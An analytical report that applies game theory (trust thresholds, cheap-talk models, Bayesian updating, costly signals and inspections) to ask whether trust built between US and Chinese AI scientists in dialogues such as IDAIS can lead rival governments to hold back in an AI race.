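# Limits on turning trust among scientists into restraint by rival governments

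## How trust among scientists could lead a rival state to hold back

Researchers in rival countries often come to know and trust one another through conferences, joint papers and unofficial talks about weapons or technology. People have long hoped that this trust could lead governments that fear each other to compete less dangerously. A good example in artificial intelligence is the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. With two colleagues, they started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western researchers draft joint statements on the dangers of AI. Both men signed the London statement of 2026, which calls on states to commit to coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological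 misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Russell and Yao have worked together for three years, so it seems safe to assume that they trust each other. But at the governmental level, their two countries "do not trust one another" on these issues, according to R. David Edelman in *From Geneva* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Edelman has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI between Brookings and Tsinghua.

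Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, set the scientists' meeting in Venice beside the manifesto of 1955 in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn of nuclear weapons together. The parallel conveys the hope well enough. It leaves out the mechanism. For the trust between two scientists to end in one of their governments holding back, four things have to happen in order:

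1. The scientists judge the other state correctly. This fails if a colleague is sincere but wrong about his own government, or does not know what it is doing.
2. Their judgement reaches the people who decide. This fails if nobody with authority is listening, or if the officials who do listen pass nothing on.
3. The decision-makers change their estimate of the rival. This fails if they hear the message and reason that a hostile rival's scientists would have sounded just as friendly.
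4. The state acts, in a way the rival can see. This fails if domestic politics blocks the decision, or if the state holds back in secret and the rival learns nothing from it.

Even if each step has decent odds, the odds that all four succeed are poor. If each had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would succeed about a quarter of the time. That would get only one state to hold back, and its rival would still have to notice and respond.

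Scientists from rival states can agree about a danger and take their message to a legislator, yet still be far from securing restraint by either government. On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill with two scholars from Beijing, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and two from North America, Max Tegmark and David Krueger. The Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that all four thought it plausible that advanced AI could become uncontrollable, and that all four wanted governments to cooperate. But one senator does not set American policy on AI, and the scholars' agreement about the danger does not settle whether Beijing would hold back if Washington did.

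### The terms

From here on, *trust* means one side's estimate of the probability that the other prefers mutual restraint to taking advantage of the first side's restraint. Two governments can dislike each other intensely and still have a good deal of trust in this sense. *Restraint* means a state's observable choice to forgo or limit something advantageous that it could do. A government that does not train a larger model because it cannot get the chips is not showing restraint, nor is one that only signs a declaration of principles.

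A *trustworthy state* would restrain itself if its rival did, while an *exploitative state* would take advantage of the rival's restraint. The two can look and sound alike from outside. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when trustworthy states can still reassure each other through costly signals, meaning acts that an exploitative state would not imitate because it would lose or risk too much. Friendly words are usually cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by saying them, they bind nobody, and the receiver cannot check them.

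A *carrier* is a person or body that takes a judgement about the rival from expert contacts to decision-makers. Some carriers are university scientists, such as Russell and Yao. Others work at a *frontier lab*, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Others work for a *government evaluator*, a state or state-backed body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute. A carrier can belong to more than one of these groups. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, lists Yao, Xue and Zeng among the leaders of CnAISDA, the AI safety institute that China founded in June 2025. Yao can therefore carry a message as a professor, a founder of IDAIS or a leader of CnAISDA, and an official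 in Beijing may give it a different weight each time.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. *Track I* talks are negotiations between officials. The United States Institute of Peace describes *Track 1.5* talks as ones where officials meet with outside experts but speak in a personal capacity. *Track II* talks bring together private experts and former officials, without serving officials. IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are both Track II. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a Track 1.5 dialogue between China and the US on nuclear strategy, which ran from 2004 to 2019 and included think-tank experts and retired officials as well as serving government and military officials.

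The tracks matter mostly for step two. Experts at USIP stress "transfer", the passing of ideas from unofficial talks to officials through briefings, memos or participants with influence in a ministry. Transfer sometimes works very well. The talks that produced the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and ended as Track I. Edelman, who has worked on both tracks, makes more modest claims for his own dialogue. Governments keep "total deniability" about what comes out of it, he told Brookings, and no Track II can claim better access than the official channel. Deniability lets participants talk freely, but it also lets a government ignore everything they said.

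The gap is currently wide in US–China talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua and a participant in the Brookings dialogue, argues that the main obstacles are "less technical than political". She reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than they used to, and that some have to worry that attending will make later travel harder. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI risks, while governments hold the authority to act on it.

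### Whose trust, and trust in what

"Trust" can refer to several beliefs here, and they are easy to confuse. Russell may believe that Yao is honest, and also that the Chinese government would accept mutual limits on AI. The American president may or may not share the second belief. Only the president's belief directly affects what the United States does, and Yao's honesty is at best indirect evidence that the Chinese government would accept limits.

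Even between heads of government, personal trust does not by itself amount to trust between states. Ku and Mitzen (2022) point out that the audience at a summit sees two persons and two states at once, and can feel relief at a handshake whether or not either leader trusts the other. They conclude that "interstate trust is not merely an interpersonal thing." However, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2019), discussing a book on trust between enemies in *Roundtable XI-4*, wrote that every negotiator he had spoken to stressed personal relations with the other side, and that most academic theory ignored them. This testimony deserves to be taken seriously, but it comes from people whom a government had sent to speak for it. A scientist's counterpart abroad usually has no such mandate, so a government can learn less from the same personal bond.

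Rivals can also cooperate out of shared interest, without trusting each other. Edelman attributes the survival of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue to mutual interest and expressly denies that it rests on mutual trust. Both governments fear, for instance, that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons. Each gains by guarding its own models against such use even if the other does nothing, so neither has to think well of its rival. Official talks can also rest on shared interest. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, but in the same speech he said he expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

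A state needs to trust its rival when holding back would hurt it if the rival did not do the same. It would need that trust to slow its development of a militarily useful model, but not to harden its own power grid.

### How much trust is enough

In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis wrote that with no authority above states to enforce agreements, policies that reward everyone if others cooperate "may bring disaster if they do not". He illustrated this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but a hunter who keeps his post after the others have left goes hungry. He argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when mutual cooperation brings large gains, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

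A short calculation puts these conditions into one rule. Take a trustworthy government that must choose between restraint and racing. If the rival restrains itself too, the government is better off by some amount *g* than it would have been by racing. If the rival races, the government is worse off by some amount *l* than it would have been by racing as well. Let *p* be its trust, and suppose for now that a trustworthy rival will in fact hold back and an exploitative one will race. Restraint then brings the gain *g* with probability *p* and the loss *l* with probability 1 − *p*, and it is the better choice when

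*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, or, rearranged, *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose that *g* is 2 and *l* is 3, so the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6, and that the government's trust starts at 0.4. Restraint then has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3, or −1, compared with racing. The government therefore races, even though it would prefer that both sides held back and thinks there is a fair chance that the rival feels the same. If its trust rose to 0.7, the expected value would be +0.5 and it would restrain itself. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *g*, *l* or *p* for a real government, but the report uses them again later as a common yardstick. For scientists to make the difference in this example, their message has to raise the government's trust from 0.4 to above 0.6. If the message raised it only to 0.55, the government would still race and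 the rival would see no change.

In this rule, a shared fear of catastrophe raises *g* because it makes mutual restraint more valuable. It doesn't change *p* unless it also gives the government evidence about the rival's preferences. If a precaution benefits the government whatever the rival does, *l* is zero or negative and no trust is needed.

Published models of an AI race have the same structure, and their results depend heavily on the payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that war, loss of control over the system and the collapse of constitutional government are such serious dangers that each state would rather stop if the other stopped. They call this a trust dilemma. Many people instead treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state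 does best by racing whatever the other does, so trust would not lead either to stop. Katzke and Futerman too conclude that a state in a trust dilemma should race once the probability that its rival will cooperate falls below a critical level.

They do not calculate that level, but their payoff table implies one. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the payoffs are 2 and 0. The 2 presumably belongs to the defector, because reading the table in the usual order gives it to the victim, which would make cooperation best in every case and contradict their text. Then *g* is 8, *l* is 1, and the threshold is one ninth, about 0.11, so a government with trust of 0.4 would hold back. Their optimism about imperfect verification comes largely from payoffs like these, which a government would not accept if it feared a rival's lead more than it feared the technology.

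*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, varies the payoffs in a model where two states each choose to race or pause, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. The outcome depends on the harm from losing control of the AI, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. Both states pause regardless of each other if the harm is very great, and both race if it is small. In between, a state that is ahead may pause while the one behind races to overtake it, or both may prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to stop. The paper calls this last situation "Trust", and it is the only one of the four in which a better estimate of the rival could change the outcome.

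Their formulas allow a rough check on the threshold of 0.6. For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race with little technical uncertainty, the "Trust" situation arises when the harm from a disaster is about 1.6 to 8.9 times the value of a safe win. Before pausing, a government would need trust of about 0.79 if the harm were 2 times that value, about 0.61 at 2.5 times, and only about 0.20 at 5 times. A threshold of 0.6 is therefore possible, but a modest change in how leaders see the danger would move it a long way. Below 1.6 times, a state would race even against a rival that had paused, which makes it exploitative by definition. Whether a state is trustworthy in this sense therefore depends partly on its leaders' beliefs about AI, which can change.

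Two simplifications make restraint look easier to achieve than it is. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor, as the rule above does, but they acknowledge that real policy results from domestic political contests, such as the American electoral cycle. Those contests can break the chain at step four even when trust is high enough. The rule also assumes that every trustworthy rival holds back, but a real one has doubts of its own and may not. If a trustworthy rival would hold back only three times in four, the trust needed in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

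Scientists can also succeed without raising trust, by persuading their own government that losing control of AI would be far worse than it had supposed. That lowers the threshold, which can fall below 0.4 with the figures just given. The joint warnings from London and Capitol Hill are better suited to this than to vouching for a rival state. Vouching leaves the payoffs unchanged, so it works only if a government has reason to trust the rival more because the rival's scientists seem sincere.

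## The realist objection: friendly scientists reveal little about their government

The *realist objection* is that goodwill among scientists gives a government no reason to believe that a rival state will restrain itself. The main argument is that a government would welcome its scientists' friendships abroad whether it sincerely wanted both sides to hold back or planned to exploit its rival's restraint. Realists, who explain world politics largely by the lack of any authority above states, add that scientists cannot bind their government even when it means well, and that a government that means well today may later change its mind.

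Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed why words fail between rivals when bluffing carries no penalty. In his model, one state decides how much to demand from another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. The second state can first announce anything it likes without penalty. If tough words led the first state to demand less, weak and strong opponents alike would use them, and the words would no longer reveal which kind of opponent was speaking. Fearon proved that, unless the first state picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

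Fearon's reasoning about states that exaggerate their toughness also applies to the worry that a state will use its scientists to exaggerate its friendliness, because an exploitative state gains at least as much from its rival's restraint as from looking tough. If trustworthy and exploitative states are equally likely to send friendly scientists, a government that put the probability of its rival being trustworthy at 0.4 before a conference should not change that estimate afterward.

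Governments discount a rival's true messages as much as its false ones. Fearon recounts that in July 1914 the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia did go to war, but the warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it would fight.

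Even when scientists plainly aren't bluffing, their sincerity reveals little about their government. Jervis's 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* helps to show why. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of him, recounts that he separated signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are too difficult or too integral to the actor to fake. A physicist's evident sincerity over dinner may well be an index, but it is an index of the physicist. Her government only had to let her travel, which is easy to do, and an exploitative government doesn't need her to lie because it can let its sincere doves go abroad and keep everyone else at home.

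Even a leader who believes that the foreign scientists have described their government correctly cannot hold that government to anything. Fearon's second explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which two states miss a bargain that both would prefer to fighting because at least one of them would have a reason to break it later and nobody could stop it. He was writing about states whose leaders can at least give orders, whereas a scientist who promises that her country will not train models beyond a certain size has no authority to make it comply. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the approach of superintelligence and gives more weight to commitment. That seems right, since a state close to a decisive lead would have an unusually good reason to break an agreement.

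John Mearsheimer is the main proponent of the claim about changing intentions. He argues that states must compete for power because they can never be sure of one another. In a 2006 interview, published in *Conversations in International Relations*, he said that future intentions are "simply unknowable". His interviewer offered the counterexample of Mikhail Gorbachev, who cut the Soviet forces most useful for a surprise attack and whom the West slowly came to believe. Mearsheimer replied that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the West was responding to its weakness rather than its good intentions. Sebastian Rosato similarly argues in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers are benign, even in supposed cases of mutual trust such as Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time.

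If no state can ever show its intentions, signals from presidents are as useless as signals from scientists, so the objection is not specific to scientists. Mearsheimer also grants that adversaries can cooperate, and he cites the arms control agreements of the Cold War. To hold back, a government needs its trust in its rival to be above a threshold, which was 0.6 in the earlier example, but it does not need certainty. A government that can never be sure of its rival could have trust of 0.3 or of 0.8, so uncertainty alone does not rule out restraint.

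A weaker version of the objection still holds, and it matters more in practice. A friendship between scientists may easily outlast the government it was supposed to be evidence about, so trust based on it can become outdated. Suppose a government has trust of 0.8 in its rival, and each year there is a 10% chance that a trustworthy rival turns exploitative after an election, a succession or a military scare. With no fresh evidence, trust falls to about 0.65 after two years and 0.58 after three, which is too low for restraint.

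### How much a biased adviser can convey

In Fearon's result, a message reveals everything or nothing, but advice usually reveals something in between. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when sending a message carries no direct penalty, how much it can convey depends on how far the speaker's wishes differ from the listener's. Their model suits the case of a scientist who returns from talks abroad and reports to her own leader.

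*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT teaching notes, sets out the simplest version, which economists call the uniform-quadratic case. Let *s* be the amount of restraint that would serve the leader best, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). The scientist knows *s*, but the leader considers every value equally likely. The leader wants to choose *s*, while the scientist wants a little more restraint, *s* + *b*, where *b* is her bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the amount the leader chooses and the amount that person wanted.

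If the leader took her figures at face value, a scientist with a bias of 0.1 who knew that *s* was 0.5 would report 0.6. The leader would learn to subtract 0.1, and she would start adding more. Exact figures therefore convey nothing reliable. A choice between two vague words can still work. Suppose she says "a little" when *s* lies below some cut *c* and "a lot" when it lies above. The leader responds with the middle of each range, which is *c*/2 or (1 + *c*)/2. For her to have no reason to cheat, she must be indifferent between the two responses when *s* is exactly at the cut, so the amount she would like, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

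*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cut falls at 0.3, and the leader chooses 0.15 after "a little" and 0.65 after "a lot". At the cut, the scientist would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. She cannot usefully add a third word, because the general condition in Wolitzky's notes requires each range to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, and three such ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if *b* is less than 1/12, or about 0.083. At *b* = 0.25 the lower range shrinks to nothing, and at that value or higher the leader learns nothing from her.

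The same formulas show how quickly her advice loses value. The last column gives the share of the leader's expected squared error that her report removes, compared with no report.

| Scientist's bias *b* | Most messages she can use | Cuts | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

A scientist with a modest lean can thus be quite useful, even though she can only say "a little" or "a lot." The leader learns the value of *s* more precisely when she argues against her own lean, because "a little" means *s* is between 0 and 0.3, while "a lot" means it is anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

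These are upper limits. Wolitzky notes that every game of this kind also has an equilibrium (a pattern of behavior from which nobody gains by departing alone) in which the listener ignores the speaker and the speaker, knowing this, says nothing informative. He also notes that the speaker can't convey any information if she always wants the listener to take the same one of two actions. A rival state choosing its messengers is in that position because, whether it is trustworthy or exploitative, it wants the other side to hold back. So is a scientist who would recommend restraint regardless of what she had seen abroad.

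The model also makes the generous assumption that the scientist knows the truth. If she learned about the rival from counterparts whom an exploitative state would also have sent, or whom their own government had deceived, she has very little reliable information to pass on, even if she is perfectly honest.

### Passing the message through advisers

Few scientists report directly to a head of government. A scientist tells an official, who tells a senior adviser, who tells the leader, and each may have their own view. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to such chains. They first considered pure-strategy equilibria, in which each person always responds the same way to the same information. In these equilibria, intermediaries can never improve on what the scientist could have told the leader directly, and their order makes no difference.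 Making an intermediary more biased either leaves the result unchanged or worsens it.

They give an example in their supplementary appendix (2011) in which the scientist with a bias of 0.1 now speaks to an adviser with a bias of 0.8, a passionate believer in restraint. When he hears "a little", he expects *s* to be 0.15 and would like the leader to choose 0.95. Since 0.65 is closer to 0.95 than 0.15 is, he reports "a lot" whatever he has heard, and the leader learns nothing. By the same arithmetic, an adviser whose bias is no greater than 0.25 in either direction would pass on either message faithfully.

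The leader can still learn what the scientist said by consulting two advisers. In the same appendix, the scientist speaks separately to two advisers, each with a bias of 0.8, and both report to the leader. If their reports conflict, the leader assumes that no restraint is warranted and chooses 0, which both advisers strongly dislike. Neither can gain by lying alone, so both can tell the truth. Wolitzky's notes call a similar device "shooting the senders". However, two advisers who share a goal could agree beforehand on a lie that benefits both. To prevent this, a government would need independent channels, such as an intelligence service and a science ministry.

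In mixed equilibria, where someone randomises, an intermediary can instead improve the message. A scientist with a bias of 0.3 is too keen on restraint for her leader to learn anything from her directly. If her reports go through a mildly sceptical adviser with a bias of −0.1, the formulas in the appendix allow an equilibrium in which she says "a little" when *s* is below 0.2 and "a lot" otherwise, and the adviser tones down "a lot" to "a little" three times in eight. The leader knows that some of the cautious reports began as enthusiastic ones, so he responds to "a little" with 0.4 and to "a lot" with 0.6. The scientist is now willing to report bad news honestly, because the leader no longer reacts to it by abandoning restraint almost entirely.

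The gain is small, about 12% of the leader's expected error. Ambrus and his co-authors show that the adviser doesn't have to act at random, because slight uncertainty about his leanings has nearly the same effect. Still, the result suggests that a sceptical official who sometimes tones down a scientist's optimism isn't always an obstacle, since without him the leader might have ignored her completely.

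### Who does the reassuring

An official who hears that the rival state deserves trust will want to know who says so. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a leader can sometimes learn more from an adviser with a known bias than from a neutral one, because advice that goes against the bias is surprising. Kydd applied a related idea to mediators in 2003, in a model that Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) lists as cheap talk. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a reason to tell each side to give way, whether or not the advice is sound, so neither side should believe him. A side is more likely to believe a mediator who favours it and still tells it to concede.

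Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be. Call the probability that a messenger reassures the government when the rival is trustworthy *r*, and the probability that he does so when it is exploitative *w*. After a reassurance, trust moves from *p* to

*p* × *r* / [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*].

Trust again starts at 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. A known advocate of accommodation reassures the government with probability 0.9 if the rival is trustworthy and 0.7 if it is exploitative, since he tends to see the best in people. After his reassurance, trust is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.42), or about 0.46, so the government still races. A known sceptic reassures the government with probability 0.6 if the rival is trustworthy and only 0.1 if it is exploitative. If she says that the rival would hold back, trust rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06), or 0.8, and the government restrains itself.

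The probabilities are invented, but the lesson does not depend on them. The effect of a reassurance depends on the ratio of *r* to *w*. To raise trust from 0.4 to 0.6, a messenger must be at least 2.25 times as likely to reassure when the rival is trustworthy as when it is not. The sceptic's ratio of 6 is high enough, but the advocate's, about 1.3, is not. A warning from the advocate would cut trust to about 0.18, but the government was already racing, so for this decision it could ignore him whatever he said.

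Scepticism alone isn't enough, because a hawk who never reassures anybody is as useless as a dove who always does. Even a discerning sceptic reassures the government less often than the advocate does: 30% of the time against 78%, with these figures. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a model of leaders and their advisers, describes a comparable trade-off between getting advice more often and getting more informative advice.

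This is a problem for the scientists who work hardest at cross-border friendship. An official will see anyone who has signed several joint statements calling for coordination on AI as an advocate, however careful her judgement. Four independent advocates would raise trust from 0.4 to about 0.65, but four who went to the same meetings and met the same counterparts would have an effect closer to that of one. A sceptic's endorsement may also become less surprising after she has attended a dialogue for ten years, if colleagues at home decide that she has grown too sympathetic to the other side.

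### What talk can still convey

Talk can still be informative, and Crawford and Sobel show that it becomes more so as the speaker's and listener's interests converge. Wolitzky notes that if the two want exactly the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything. Trager gives the example of a job applicant who claims to be an experienced pilot. If the other vacancy is for a flight steward, the employer has some reason to believe the claim, because an impostor would have to fly the plane. Chinese and American scientists warning each other about a dangerous fault in a widely used model are in a similar position. But in most such cases each government would take precautions anyway, so little trust is needed.

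A speaker with a strong general bias can sometimes still make a credible comparison. In an example from Wolitzky's notes, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take one at most. The seller would exaggerate the value of either, but he doesn't mind which one the buyer takes, so he can honestly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By analogy, a scientist whom nobody believes when she says her government would hold back might still be believed when she says it is more likely to accept limits on automated cyberattacks than limits on training. This works only if she has no preference between the two, and Wolitzky doubts whether such equilibria survive when the speaker has a small preference.

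Trager mainly disputes the belief that private diplomacy without costs cannot inform an adversary at all. In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. No German leader had staked anything in public, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Trager argues that a threat is dangerous to make if the other side believes it, because a threatened state may find new allies, arm itself or strike first. A state that cares little about the issue would rather not run that risk, so a threat is evidence that the state making it cares about the issue.

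Trager's argument is a good answer to the claim that cheap talk never matters, and Fearon concedes in a footnote that it can affect some kinds of bargaining. The argument is less helpful for judging reassurances. The German message was credible because it was unwelcome and sending it risked Russian goodwill, whereas an exploitative state loses nothing when its rival believes a friendly message. If anything, Trager's argument suggests that governments should pay more attention when foreign scientists bring bad news, such as that their leaders would reject a limit everyone in the discussion supports.

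Reputation also gives some reason to believe what scientists say about their governments. Trager cites work by Anne Sartori on states that avoid bluffing so that others will believe them next time, and Fearon allows for the same effect when similar dealings recur often enough. Scientists who meet every year have reputations of this sort. A physicist who has been right about her own government three times deserves more attention than a stranger. But the reputation at risk is hers, and an exploitative government may be quite willing to sacrifice it.

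The best reply to this objection is that scientists can tell each other things that the listener can check. Joel Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a game of verifiable information as one in which each type of speaker has a signal that no other type can send. Such models usually assume that people may withhold information but cannot lie, as Navin Kartik notes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Much of what scientists tell one another comes close to this. If a Chinese laboratory reports that a certain test exposes models that hide their abilities, an American laboratory can run the test, though no experiment can check a Chinese scientist's statement that "our government would stop if yours did".

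Checkable facts can still change what a government does, even if it trusts the rival's intentions no more than before. For example, scientists from both countries might demonstrate a way to detect large training runs early. A government that held back would then lose less if the rival cheated, because it could resume sooner. In the running example, if that loss fell from 3 to 1 while the gain from mutual restraint stayed at 2, the trust needed for restraint would fall from 0.6 to about 0.33, so trust of 0.4 would be enough.

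Governments can still decide which facts their scientists may share. A refusal looks suspicious when proof would be easy to supply, but Fearon notes that states also hide their capabilities because disclosure could make them vulnerable. A laboratory that refuses to show its training records might be concealing a violation, or it might just as well be protecting military secrets for a government that would willingly show restraint.

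## What makes a signal of restraint believable

A government that wants its rival's trust can send a costly signal by holding back on something first, rather than relying on its scientists' word. In Kydd's model of such signals, two states first choose whether to cooperate on one issue, such as a limited cut in forces, and later whether to cooperate on their main dispute. Each state knows its own intentions but not the other's, and revises its trust between the two decisions after seeing what the other did.

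In the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020), a state is either trustworthy or exploitative. On the main issue, either type gets a payoff of 0 if both states compete and −1 if it cooperates alone. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other; for an exploitative state, these two payoffs are reversed. Payoffs on the first issue are the same figures multiplied by that issue's size relative to the main issue.

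If the main issue were the only one, a trustworthy state with these payoffs would need trust above 0.5 to cooperate, so with trust of 0.4 it would compete. Now suppose that trustworthy states cooperate on the first issue and exploitative ones do not, and that a trustworthy state cooperates on the main issue only if both sides cooperated on the first. When the two issues are equally large, a trustworthy state that cooperates on the first has a 0.4 chance of meeting another trustworthy state and getting 2 on each issue, and a 0.6 chance of losing 1 on the first issue and then competing on the main one. It can therefore expect 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.0, compared with 0.4 if it competes from the start. An exploitative state that pretends to be trustworthy can expect 0.6, less than the 0.8 it would get by exploiting its rival at once.

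The outcome depends on the size of the first issue:

| Size of first issue (main issue = 1) | Trustworthy state cooperates | Trustworthy state competes | Exploitative state pretends | Exploitative state competes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 4.0 |

At 0.5, an exploitative state would cooperate at first and then cheat on the main issue, so cooperation would prove little. At 5, even a trustworthy state is too afraid to cooperate. The two types behave differently only at 1. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than exploitative ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Trustworthy states are more willing here because both types lose the same amount when a rival cheats them, but only an exploitative state gives up something it wants by not cheating first.

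Kydd later argued that a suitable first step exists "no matter how mistrustful" the two states are. The payoffs above support him, but they also show that this step may be hard to choose when trust is low. When trust *t* is below 0.5, the first issue separates the two types if its size relative to the main issue is between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). That range is 0.8 to 4 when trust is 0.4, but only 0.20 to 0.25 when trust is 0.1. No government can measure the stakes of a dispute that precisely, or know how its rival measures them.

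### Why expense alone is not enough

Suppose that being trusted is worth 2 to a trustworthy state, which can then hold back safely, and 4 to an exploitative state, which gains a rival off its guard. A signal that burdens both equally cannot show that its sender is trustworthy. Both would send it if the burden were 1, neither would if it were 5, and only the exploitative state would if it were 3. Now suppose that the signal is accepting an inspection, which sets the trustworthy state back by 1 and the exploitative state by 5. Only the trustworthy state lets the inspectors in, because it gains 1 overall while the exploitative state would lose 1.

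The assumption that an exploitative state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one is realistic for AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Whatever its intentions, the United States would want to avoid a preventive attack while building that lead. An aggressive United States would also gain the chance to dominate everyone else afterwards, so it would pay at least as much as a restrained one to seem harmless. They conclude that money spent up front, which a state loses however it behaves later, is a poor way to demonstrate restraint.

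Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a credible signal has to hurt only a dishonest sender. A leader who would suffer for breaking a promise loses nothing by making it if he intends to keep it. However, Yoder argues that such signals are scarcer when states want to seem peaceful than when they want to seem tough. Voters may punish a leader for backing down from a threat, but they rarely mind if he breaks a promise to a rival. Cutting an army is more convincing, but it can leave even a peaceful state exposed to other enemies.

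A government could act on a signal of restraint even if exploitative states fake it fairly often. As with a messenger's reassurance, the signal raises trust from 0.4 to at least 0.6 only if trustworthy states are at least 2.25 times as likely to send it as exploitative ones. If trustworthy states always send it, exploitative ones can fake it up to 4/9 of the time, or about 44%. If trustworthy states sent it only half the time because they feared other enemies, that limit would fall to about 22%.

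### Personal sacrifice and better inspections

Even a physicist who gives up a career in weapons research, or goes to prison for criticising it, proves only her own sincerity, not her government's, because the government bears none of the loss.

How a government treats a scientist can be informative because the government chooses it. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev freed the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, from internal exile. George Shultz, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that the release had impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics. Domestic choices like this have an advantage over arms cuts as a first step. A rival can't do much to exploit a prisoner's release, so a leader who distrusts that rival can still make a large gesture. But a government's domestic and foreign aims may have little to do with each other. A state might require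 strict safety tests of its own AI companies because it fears unrest at home, and still intend to exploit its rival's restraint.

Scientists can help their government more by designing an inspection that does little harm to an honest state and much more to a dishonest one. Suppose that inspectors cause disruption worth 1 wherever they go. A state caught cheating also loses the 4 it hoped to gain from being trusted, and another 4 when its rival rearms. With an even chance of getting caught, a cheating state has an expected loss of 1 + ½ × 8, or 5, as in the example above, which is more than the 4 it hopes to gain. With a one-in-four chance, the expected loss is only 3, so the state would accept the inspection and risk getting caught. The inspection begins to deter cheating when the chance of detection passes 37.5%, and a better sensor or statistical test could raise the chance above that threshold.

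It matters just as much that an honest state would accept the inspection. If an inspection also exposed military secrets worth 2, a trustworthy state would lose 3 by accepting it, which is more than it gains by being trusted. If a wrongly accused state loses the benefit of trust and then suffers the same further loss of 4, a trustworthy state would also refuse any inspection that raised a false alarm more than one time in six. Seismic stations near nuclear test sites protected secrets well, since they could register an explosion without letting foreigners see the weapon.

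### How people respond to costly signals

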